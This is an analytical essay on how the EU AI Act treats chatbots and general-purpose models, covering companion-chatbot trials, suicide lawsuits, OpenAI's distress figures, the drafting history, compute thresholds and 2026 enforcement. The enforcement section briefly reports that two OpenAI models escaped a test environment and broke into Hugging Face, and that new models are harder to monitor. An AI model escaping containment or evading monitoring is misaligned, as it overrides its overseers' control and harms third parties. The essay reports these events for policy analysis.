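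*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, describes a smaller trial with less worrying results. The trial randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people, and four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a small or rare effect, but it is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive for most people who try them.

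The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), followed real users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year. It reports that sustained companionship use predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Of the 1,182 users who began the study, only 439 answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the adjustment works only if its assumptions about who dropped out are right. Users also chose for themselves whether to use a companion, so unhappiness may have led to the use as well as resulted from it.

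None of these trials tested the repeated reminders that the Commission wants for companion chatbots. By interrupting a long session, a reminder might help even a user who already knows the chatbot is a machine. But people might also stop noticing the reminders, as the Commission warns.

### The death cases

Trials like these monitor their participants and would stop if someone were in danger. The gravest allegations against chatbots come from lawsuits.

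In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in federal court in Florida in 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations with characters on the service. She alleged that the product drew him into an emotional and sexualised relationship, and that its characters presented themselves as a real person and as a licensed psychotherapist. A duty to disclose directly addresses the alleged deception, but it would not necessarily prevent harm from the relationship, because a child could be harmed while knowing that the character was artificial. Character.AI already displayed a message saying that its characters' statements were made up. The judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot caused the death.

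Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 at the age of 16, and his parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in a California state court that August. The family alleges that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him towards help. The complaint is mainly about what ChatGPT wrote to a boy who was telling it about his suicidal thoughts, and whether he mistook ChatGPT for a person is not central to it.

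In both cases, the boys' deaths and their use of the chatbots are established facts, but the claim that the chatbots caused the deaths is an allegation. Transcripts can prove what a chatbot wrote and may show that it answered a suicidal child dangerously, but they can't show by themselves what would have happened without it. That depends on the rest of the child's life, and experts may disagree about it. A complaint also presents the passages that best support the plaintiff's side. Even if a court accepted every allegation, two cases would prove that such a death can happen but would provide almost no evidence of how often it does.

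### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI has published estimates of how often dangerous conversations take place. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the share of weekly users whose conversations contained certain warning signs. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the shares into numbers of people, using a total of roughly 800 million weekly users:

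| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The numbers also depend on a detection system that makes mistakes, and false positives can greatly inflate the count when a condition is rare. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide, and a detector finds all of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,150 people, of whom only 13% would be planning suicide. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to tolerate some false positives, but it did not publish its error rate. It also warned that the estimates might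 change materially as its methods improved. The estimates are now more than a year old and cover only one company's product.

Even if they were exact, these figures would show how many people were in distress, not how many ChatGPT had harmed. Someone who is already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour, and may be better or worse off for it. The figure for emotional attachment comes closest to measuring an effect of the product, since nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it. But OpenAI counted signs of possible attachment and did not measure what happened to these users.

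The figures are more useful for showing how much depends on the quality of the replies. If more than a million people a week do mention suicidal plans, a failure in even 1% of those cases would affect more than 10,000 people a week. OpenAI responded by changing how ChatGPT behaves. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that apply its safety rules more consistently, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported. By late October it had also retrained its default model, widened access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks.

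In the company's own automated tests, the new model gave acceptable answers in 91% of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o counted 52% fewer undesirable answers on these topics, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time in this kind of review. These measures aim to reduce harms that a notice does not prevent, and a provider can comply with Article 50 without taking any of them.

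### Why the total harm is still unknown

The lawsuits and OpenAI's percentages don't show that chatbots are harming people on a large scale. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, and some of them will become psychotic or die by suicide in any given week even if chatbots don't make this more likely. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots, which this evidence doesn't allow.

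Trials do allow it, but they are too small and too short to detect rare events reliably. If a chatbot caused a severe crisis in one of every 10,000 users, a trial with 2,000 participants would have about an 82% chance of including no cases. Among 800 million users, the same rate would mean 80,000 crises. So the mild average effects in the trials could occur with or without a serious problem among a small minority of users.

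Companion use is also common enough that its benefits matter. In a survey before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, far more often through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT than through companion apps. Fang and colleagues review earlier studies that reported less loneliness after even short use, and sometimes help in preventing suicide. These reports have the same weakness as the reports of harm, because people who find a chatbot helpful are more likely to keep using it and to answer surveys about it.

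The same person can also both benefit from a chatbot and depend on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. It also cites a study in which users of Replika, a companion app, reported intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. A rule that forced companies to suddenly make their chatbots less warm could therefore hurt some of the people it was meant to protect.

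## How general-purpose models were added to the EU law

The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI, which companies sell without a particular use in mind. Lawmakers began drafting such rules that year, and the final text they agreed on in December 2023 had a separate chapter for them. ChatGPT, which is commonly credited with the change, only partly explains it, because the drafting began before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Generative AI had not featured prominently in lawmakers' plans as recently as February 2023, according to *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, by Reuters reporters Coulter and Mukherjee.

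The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments meet, can both amend a Commission proposal. The Council's presidency, which passes to a different country every six months, writes the Council's drafts. Once both have a position, the Parliament and the Council negotiate a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues.

### The Council's drafts

Slovenia held the presidency in late 2021 and wrote the first partial draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November. A new Article 52a provided that selling or using a "general purpose AI system" would not by itself bring the system under the Act. The recital, reproduced in the think tank Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), listed question answering among the functions of such systems and stated that they have no intended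 purpose. The risk tiers depended on intended purpose, so these systems did not fit into any of them. Anyone who gave such a system a purpose covered by the Act would become its provider.

Under this draft, OpenAI would have had no duties for the model behind ChatGPT. It would probably still have had to tell ChatGPT's users that they were talking to a machine, because the draft kept the disclosure duty for systems intended to interact with people. A small company that used the same model to rank job applicants would have had all the high-risk duties, including those for training data it had never seen.

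France, which held the next presidency, reversed this approach in the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May. The draft deleted Article 52a and placed duties on the provider of any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. Providers would have had to manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation and instructions, and make the system accurate and secure. France left out the requirements for human oversight and automatic logging, presumably because they depend on the particular use. For these duties, the draft redefined "intended purpose" to mean possible high-risk use, a sharp departure from product law.

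The French draft also exempted small and medium-sized companies, so a start-up could have released a powerful model without any of these duties. Larger providers could avoid the duties by explicitly excluding high-risk uses in the instructions, provided they did so in good faith and did not have sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system.

The Czech presidency kept the exemption for providers that excluded high-risk uses, but it delayed the duties. Under the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had adopted detailed rules on how to adapt them. The Commission would have up to 18 months from the Act's entry into force to do so, and national governments would keep the final say. The Czech presidency also tightened the exemption by requiring providers to act on any misuse they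 detected or heard about, in proportion to its scale and seriousness. The French draft had required them to act on "statistically significant trends" of misuse.

The governments' ambassadors unanimously approved this position on 18 November 2022, 12 days before ChatGPT appeared, so it was not a response to the chatbot. They sent the text unchanged to the ministers, who adopted it on 6 December.

ChatGPT would have come under the new duties because anyone can ask it to compare job applications. OpenAI could have claimed the exemption by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, thought this option reduced providers' safety incentives to "potentially close to zero". That seems too pessimistic, because they did not consider the good-faith condition. A company with 100 million users could hardly claim to have no reason to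 expect misuse. Still, an authority would have had to show what the company had reason to believe, and many providers would probably have added the exclusion and kept it unless someone objected.

### Text generators on the high-risk list

Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who were leading the European Parliament's work on the Act, published a draft report in April 2022. They wrote that the Act should not exclude any type of AI system in advance, "including general purpose AI". One amendment in the draft would have added certain text generators to Annex III. It covered systems intended to write complex text, such as news articles, novels and scientific papers, from limited human input, if the result would falsely appear to be authentic human work. The two members gave the potential for deception as their reason.

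Another amendment in the same report would have made AI high-risk if its provider intended it for children and it significantly affected their cognitive or emotional development. On its face, this would have covered a companion chatbot made for children, but not a general chatbot offered to adults. The final Annex III does not include this category.

The text-generator proposal attracted wide attention only after ChatGPT's release. Benifei and Tudorache circulated a new version of Annex III on 6 February 2023, and PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act* reported that it would cover systems like ChatGPT. The Center for Data Innovation's *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU is Regulating by Outrage* (2023) objected that the proposal ignored differences between uses, such as that invented content is harmless in a novel but not in a scientific journal. The think tank warned that helpful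 writing and programming tools such as Grammarly and GitHub Copilot would become high-risk too.

A reply, *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, quoted two versions of the amendment with exceptions that the critics had missed. One version exempted text that a person reviews and for which someone in the EU is legally responsible, and the other exempted evidently artistic or fictional work. The reply also argued that the proposal didn't cover ChatGPT, because its users know that a machine wrote the text and decide for themselves what to do with it. That reading is reasonable, but the amendment referred to text that would deceive "a person", who could also be a teacher reading a student's essay.

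Whichever reading was right, the proposal dealt with only one danger of chatbots, deception. The Commission had raised the same concern in 2021, but the amendment attached much heavier duties to it. Helberger and Diakopoulos pointed out that a lack of authenticity was not necessarily the main problem, and mentioned factual mistakes and too much reliance on ChatGPT's legal expertise. Under the amendment, a program that secretly wrote newspaper columns could have been high-risk, but giving dangerous advice to someone who knew it was a machine would not have made a chatbot high-risk.

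Table.Media's *AI Act: ChatGPT not a high-risk system* (2023) reported on 26 April that Benifei and Tudorache had deleted the proposed entry. In May, Euronews (2023) reported that lawmakers said chatbots would not count as high-risk.

### Parliament's duties for foundation models

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). The position included new rules for "foundation models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition of a foundation model as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

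Before releasing such a model, its provider would have had to meet requirements including identifying risks, testing the model and documenting it, whatever customers planned to do with it. Gstrein and colleagues, citing a parliamentary adviser's account, explain that Parliament wanted to deal with problems such as language bias early in development. According to Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, the duties would have applied equally to a model sold on its own and to one inside a product.

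OpenAI would therefore have had duties for the model behind ChatGPT, and could not have avoided them by excluding high-risk uses. It would also have had to tell ChatGPT's users that they were talking to a machine. The law firm Fieldfisher thought models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately if the draft had been in force. This shows how far the requirements were from common practice in 2023, but it is a poor prediction, since companies would have had time to adapt before the duties applied.

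### Three governments object

In autumn 2023 the negotiators were moving towards a compromise that put heavier duties on the models with the greatest potential impact, but it almost failed. At a Council working group on 9 November, some governments opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The most important opponents were France, Germany and Italy. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany developed such models and stood to gain from lighter rules.

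On 18 November 2023, Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the danger comes from what people use AI systems for, not from the underlying technology. Under their plan, as summarised in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would follow a code of conduct and publish technical information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. Developers could face penalties only after repeatedly breaching the code. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* describes it as voluntary rules that would bind the companies that signed up to them.

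The plan would have left the tiers in place for products built on a model. ChatGPT would still have needed its notice, and a recruitment tool using the same model would still have been high-risk. OpenAI would have had to publish information about the model itself but would have faced no penalty for a first failure. Benifei had already said on 15 November that leaving foundation models out of the Act and covering them in later rules was "not the desired scenario".

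The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after what Gstrein and colleagues call a 36-hour marathon. The deal set binding duties for providers of general-purpose models, with further duties for those offering the most capable ones. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the rules for these models began to apply in August 2025.

Under the final Act, OpenAI must therefore meet the duties in the new chapter as the provider of a general-purpose model. Because it also provides ChatGPT, it must meet the disclosure duty that the Commission proposed in 2021.

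### What changed after ChatGPT

The main ideas in these drafts appeared in the following order:

| Date | Idea | Before ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Whoever gives a general-purpose system a regulated use becomes its provider | Yes |
| April 2022 | Some text generators are high-risk | Yes |
| May 2022 | General-purpose systems have duties if they could have high-risk uses | Yes |
| May 2022 | Providers can avoid those duties by excluding high-risk uses | Yes |
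| June 2023 | Foundation models have duties whatever their use | No |
| Autumn 2023 | Models with the greatest potential impact have heavier duties | No |

The release of ChatGPT cannot explain the first four ideas, but it plausibly explains much of what followed. Within about a year, lawmakers had dropped the exemption and the delay in the Council's text and adopted duties that apply to a model regardless of its use. Gstrein and colleagues call Parliament's June 2023 text the first to take full account of developments in general-purpose AI. The order of events doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused each change, but the February headlines suggest how much it had raised the political stakes.

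The early drafts also suggest that the Commission could have foreseen the problem. Seven months after the April 2021 proposal, Slovenian officials were writing about AI that answers questions and has no intended purpose, though no chatbot had reached a mass public in the meantime. Their solution was weak, but they had identified the problem from the same kind of evidence the Commission had when it made the proposal.

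### Regulating models or regulating uses

A disagreement about who controls the risk lay behind the drafting. Helberger and Diakopoulos argued that the Act's method fails for general-purpose AI because the professional user, not the provider, decides what the system is for and therefore whether it is high-risk. They thought the heavy duties would come too late if they began only when somebody put the system to a high-risk use, because bias or unlawfully collected data in the model would already have spread into many products. But they also thought the Act would regulate far too much if it treated every system that could have a high-risk use as high-risk.

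They proposed a separate "general-risk" category with duties suited to such systems. Because nobody could predict all the risks, they also wanted providers of very large generative models to regularly monitor and reduce risks to society, as the EU's Digital Services Act already required of very large online platforms. They wanted regulators to check whether the contracts between providers and users were fair, because those contracts would in practice determine who was responsible for what.

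Maastricht University's *AI-assisted consumer* points out that if a company that builds a specialised product on OpenAI's model becomes the provider, the duties pass from OpenAI, which knows the model best, to a company that may know little about how it works.

Opponents of rules for models pointed out that a model can do nothing until somebody uses it. Gerlach, in *The case of the EU AI Act*, argued that one language model may underlie hundreds of applications, and that a wide range of abilities is not in itself a high risk. On this view, the company that deploys a system should assess the risk because it knows who will use the system and what could go wrong. BusinessEurope, a business lobby, had similarly objected to the Council's planned position, saying that broad rules for general-purpose systems went against the logic of a risk-based law.

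Gerlach also cited a survey by appliedAI in which between 33% and 50% of European start-ups thought their technology might be high-risk under the draft Act. The Commission had expected 5% to 15%. About 45% of the start-ups considered their system to be general-purpose AI. These were the companies' own guesses about an unfinished law, but they suggest that treating every general-purpose system as high-risk would have affected far more companies than the few that train large models.

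### One model in a hundred products

To see where each argument works, suppose that a hundred products use the same language model. Ninety do things like suggest recipes or explain refund policies. Nine rank job applicants or score exams, and one is a general chatbot for the public.

Suppose first that the model has learned to rate people with foreign-sounding names lower. If the law regulates only uses, the nine companies with high-risk products must each look for this bias and try to correct it, probably without access to the training data. The developer could reduce the bias once for all nine, which might also help the other ninety-one products, whose makers have no duty to look for it. This case supports Helberger and Diakopoulos's argument.

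Suppose the model misinterprets one text in twenty. That hardly matters for recipes, but a student could lose a university place because of it. The developer cannot judge whether the error rate is acceptable without knowing the use, and only the company that makes the exam product can decide when a teacher should check a score. Holding the model to the standard for exams would also make the ninety harmless products more expensive for little benefit. On this point, Gerlach and the three governments have the better argument.

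General chatbots are the hardest case for regulating only uses, because no downstream company chooses their purpose. The person using one at home does, and may ask for a recipe in the morning and for advice about suicidal thoughts at night. The Act places no duties on that person, so if the risk lies in the application, the provider is the only company left to manage it. Rules for the model alone would not be enough either, because the provider also decides how the finished chatbot behaves, such as how warmly it talks to a lonely user or whether it suggests a break.

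The two sides disagreed less on substance than their slogans suggest. Gerlach accepted that developers should test their models thoroughly before release and document the models' limits, and the three governments wanted developers to publish the results of bias studies. Neither side proposed dropping the high-risk duties for products such as recruitment software. They mainly disagreed about whether the law should force developers to do this work, with penalties from the start. Developers have some commercial reason to do it anyway, because their customers need the information, but that reason is weaker when a few developers supply most of the market and can dictate contract terms.

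### Why the rules for models sit beside the tiers

If the negotiators had created a fifth tier for general-purpose models, it would not have worked like the others, because the tiers classify a system by its use and a model has no single use. In the imaginary case, the same model would be used in products in the high-risk, disclosure and minimal-risk tiers. If the law gave the model the tier of its riskiest product, the recipe app would depend on a high-risk model, and the model's tier could change whenever a customer launched a new product. If it used the tier of the model's most common use instead, the developer would have few duties even though employers relied on the model to select staff.

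Separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models avoid this problem. According to the European Parliament's research note, the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. An authority can examine a model's capabilities without knowing how every customer will use it. The model's developer and the company that makes the exam product can both have duties without having to do each other's work.

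The arrangement was also politically convenient, because France, Germany and Italy could say that the tiers still regulated applications, while Parliament got binding duties for developers. Helberger and Diakopoulos had proposed something similar, but their general-risk category was meant to cover systems such as ChatGPT as well as the models inside them. The final Act defines a "general-purpose AI system" as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes, but it does not give these systems their own tier. A general chatbot is therefore classified by the same questions about intended purpose as a single-purpose system such as a spam filter.

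Under the Council's 2022 drafts, every possible high-risk use of such a product counted as intended unless the provider ruled it out in good faith. Lawmakers dropped that rule from the final Act. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems bring back much of it as an interpretation of "intended purpose", but they omit the good-faith test and are not legally binding.

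## How the category for powerful models works and what it misses

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has two levels. Every provider of such a model must document it and publish some information about its training. Providers of systemic-risk models, meant to be the most advanced ones, must also test them for large-scale dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. Most chatbots fall in the Act's disclosure tier, which doesn't require testing or incident reports, so only the upper level of this chapter could require either for them.

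### What counts as a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer is still using for research, development or prototyping before release. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, includes the definition on the *Article 51* page of its annotated copy of the law.

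In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a more practical test. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a model will normally count as general-purpose if its training took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. These criteria are only indicative. A weather model isn't general-purpose however much computing its training took, and a model below the computing threshold can qualify if it is versatile enough. The model behind an open-ended chatbot will usually qualify, since it generates language and can deal with almost any subject.

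According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that models under a qualifying open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless they are systemic-risk models. None of these duties sets a standard for how a model talks to people.

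### How a model enters the upper category

The Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on them.

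Most models enter the category through a compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, a hundred times the guidelines' figure for a general-purpose model. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It bears the burden of proof, so the model stays in the category if the Commission finds the argument insufficiently supported.

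The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* begins its list with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the computation used. The annex also includes the number of registered users. After six months, the provider may ask the Commission to reconsider, but only with new reasons.

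### One companion chatbot on two models

Developers commonly estimate training computation with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

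Take one model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and another with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The larger model is at nearly four times the threshold, and the smaller one is 37% below it. The smaller model's developer could train it on up to about 23.8 trillion tokens, over 50% more than it did, without crossing the threshold.

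A company could build the same companion chatbot on either model:

| | On the larger model | On the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of the model's developer | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary |
| Article 50 duty to the companion's users | Tell them that it is AI | Tell them that it is AI |

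The two versions might be much the same for a lonely user. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, warm versions of a 70-billion-parameter model increased people's wish for AI companionship.

The additional duties also fall on the model's developer, which may know little about the companion. If the developer offers the model for download, the companion company can run it on its own computers, and the developer may never see a conversation.

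### From legal duties to a Code of Practice

Article 55 states the additional duties in general terms. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into commitments. Companies sign it voluntarily, and following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter apply only to providers of systemic-risk models.

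The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. Before release, a provider that has signed the Code must:

1. identify the systemic risks and describe how each could come about
2. test the model and estimate the probability and severity of each harm
3. compare the results with limits it has set in advance, leaving a safety margin
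4. add safeguards or hold the model back if a risk is unacceptable, then assess it again

The provider chooses the limits itself but must justify them. For the most important risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model has not reached. It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

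After release, the provider must keep monitoring the model and give independent evaluators free access to it. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two of the deadlines for reporting incidents: two days if the model causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

These commitments include much of what the 2021 proposal left out for chatbots, such as testing before release and keeping a record of serious harm. But providers mostly have to look for systemic risks, and many of the harms reported from conversations may not count as systemic.

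### Which conversational harms count as systemic

Signatories must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control over a model, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code gives examples for them to consider. The harms that people have attributed to chatbots fit into this scheme unevenly:

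| Harm | Place in the Code's lists of risks |
|---|---|
| Persuasion aimed at a whole population | Always assessed, as harmful manipulation |
| Damage to public mental health | An example to consider |
| False content | An example to consider |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Not named |
| Dangerous replies to a suicidal user | Not named |

The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The description applies particularly to conversations of several turns and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A political campaign that used a chatbot like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments would fit it well. It is a poor fit for a companion chatbot that makes a lonely person reluctant to log off, because even if the same thing happens to thousands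 of others, there may be nobody pursuing a strategy against a population.

A provider could treat emotional dependence as a risk to public mental health, but it would then have to decide whether that risk is systemic. Under the Code, an essential characteristic of systemic risks is that they are specific to high-impact capabilities. If a model below the threshold can also make people attached to it, the provider has a good argument that dependence isn't specific to the most advanced models. But under the Code, some risks also grow with a model's reach, and the number of end-users is listed as a possible source of risk. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could affect public mental health even if each conversation carried only a small danger. The provider makes the first judgement about which risks are systemic, and it has a reason to identify fewer of them.

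Incident reporting may cover some of what the risk assessment leaves out. Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident to include a person's death or serious harm to a person's health. The provider of a systemic-risk model might therefore have to report a death linked to its chatbot, even if it had never classed emotional harm as a systemic risk. A company whose companion chatbot runs on a model below the systemic-risk threshold has no such duty under this chapter.

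### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties for models in the first year they applied. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to request documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrections and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives a maximum fine equal to that for a breach of Article 50. The AI Office also enforces the rules for AI systems built on their provider's own model, so it supervises ChatGPT as well as the model behind it.

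The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. A year earlier, the Code's lead drafters had supported a call to expand the Office's safety unit to 100. An official told Tech Policy Press that the Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*).

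On 24 August 2026 the AI Office used its new power to request information from companies with general-purpose AI (GPAI) models for the first time, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler also reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received requests.

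The requests followed incidents with advanced models over the summer. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post.

The same incident raised doubt about when the duties begin. According to the article in Huxiu, they may not cover a model that does damage during testing, because the Act's definition excludes models still in development. This may be too pessimistic, since a provider must notify the Commission once it knows a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before release. The Code's signatories also promise to assess risks during development.

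On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the detailed procedure for fines was still a draft (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Companion chatbots have received less attention. Members of the Act's advisory forum discussed them that month as one possible subject for future work.

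### Abilities that the threshold does not measure

A model's abilities depend on more than the computation used to train it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a summary of a legal article, lists more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine the threshold.

As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Its own training may use far less than 10²⁵ FLOP even though much of its skill comes from a model above that threshold.

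Reinforcement learning is a form of later training in which the developer rewards the replies it wants. The computation it uses counts towards the threshold, because Article 51 refers to the cumulative amount. But later training can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour while adding little to the total. Hackenburg and colleagues found that later training could affect persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computation would be expected to.

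The threshold also does not count the computing power used when a model runs. If a developer lets a model work through a problem at length before answering, it may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. Under the Code, providers should consider the computing power available to a model in use, but only once the model is in the upper category.

The threshold can also cover too many models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that a handful of companies developed systemic-risk models. The Code's lead drafters wrote their chapter assuming that about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced. Each provider would have to assess its models and report on them, and the AI Office would have to read the reports. The drafters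 suggested raising the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, or using measures other than computation. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when needed to reflect the state of the art, but it was still 10²⁵ in the text of 27 July 2026.

A higher threshold would make the category fit the most advanced models better, but it would not help chatbot users. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, the 405-billion-parameter model in the example would fall below it, but users would be just as attached to the model. A moving threshold makes sense for cyberattacks, because the newest abilities may defeat existing defences, but a chatbot is no less likely to encourage a suicidal teenager after a competitor releases a better model.

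### A protein model outside the category

Some potentially dangerous models may not reach even the lower level. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to develop medicines, but Qureshi and colleagues argue that it could also help someone design a biological weapon. The smallest version is free to download.

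A model must be general-purpose before the Commission can treat it as a systemic-risk model. ESM3 performs several tasks within biology, and even its smallest version has more than a billion parameters, which one of the Act's recitals treats as a sign of generality. Annex XIII includes biological sequences among the kinds of input and output that the Commission may consider. But the Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion, apparently meaning human language, and ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

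It is uncertain how much danger this leaves. The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps and rates four as ones ESM3 could make easier. It calls these ratings subjective and untested, and cites other researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

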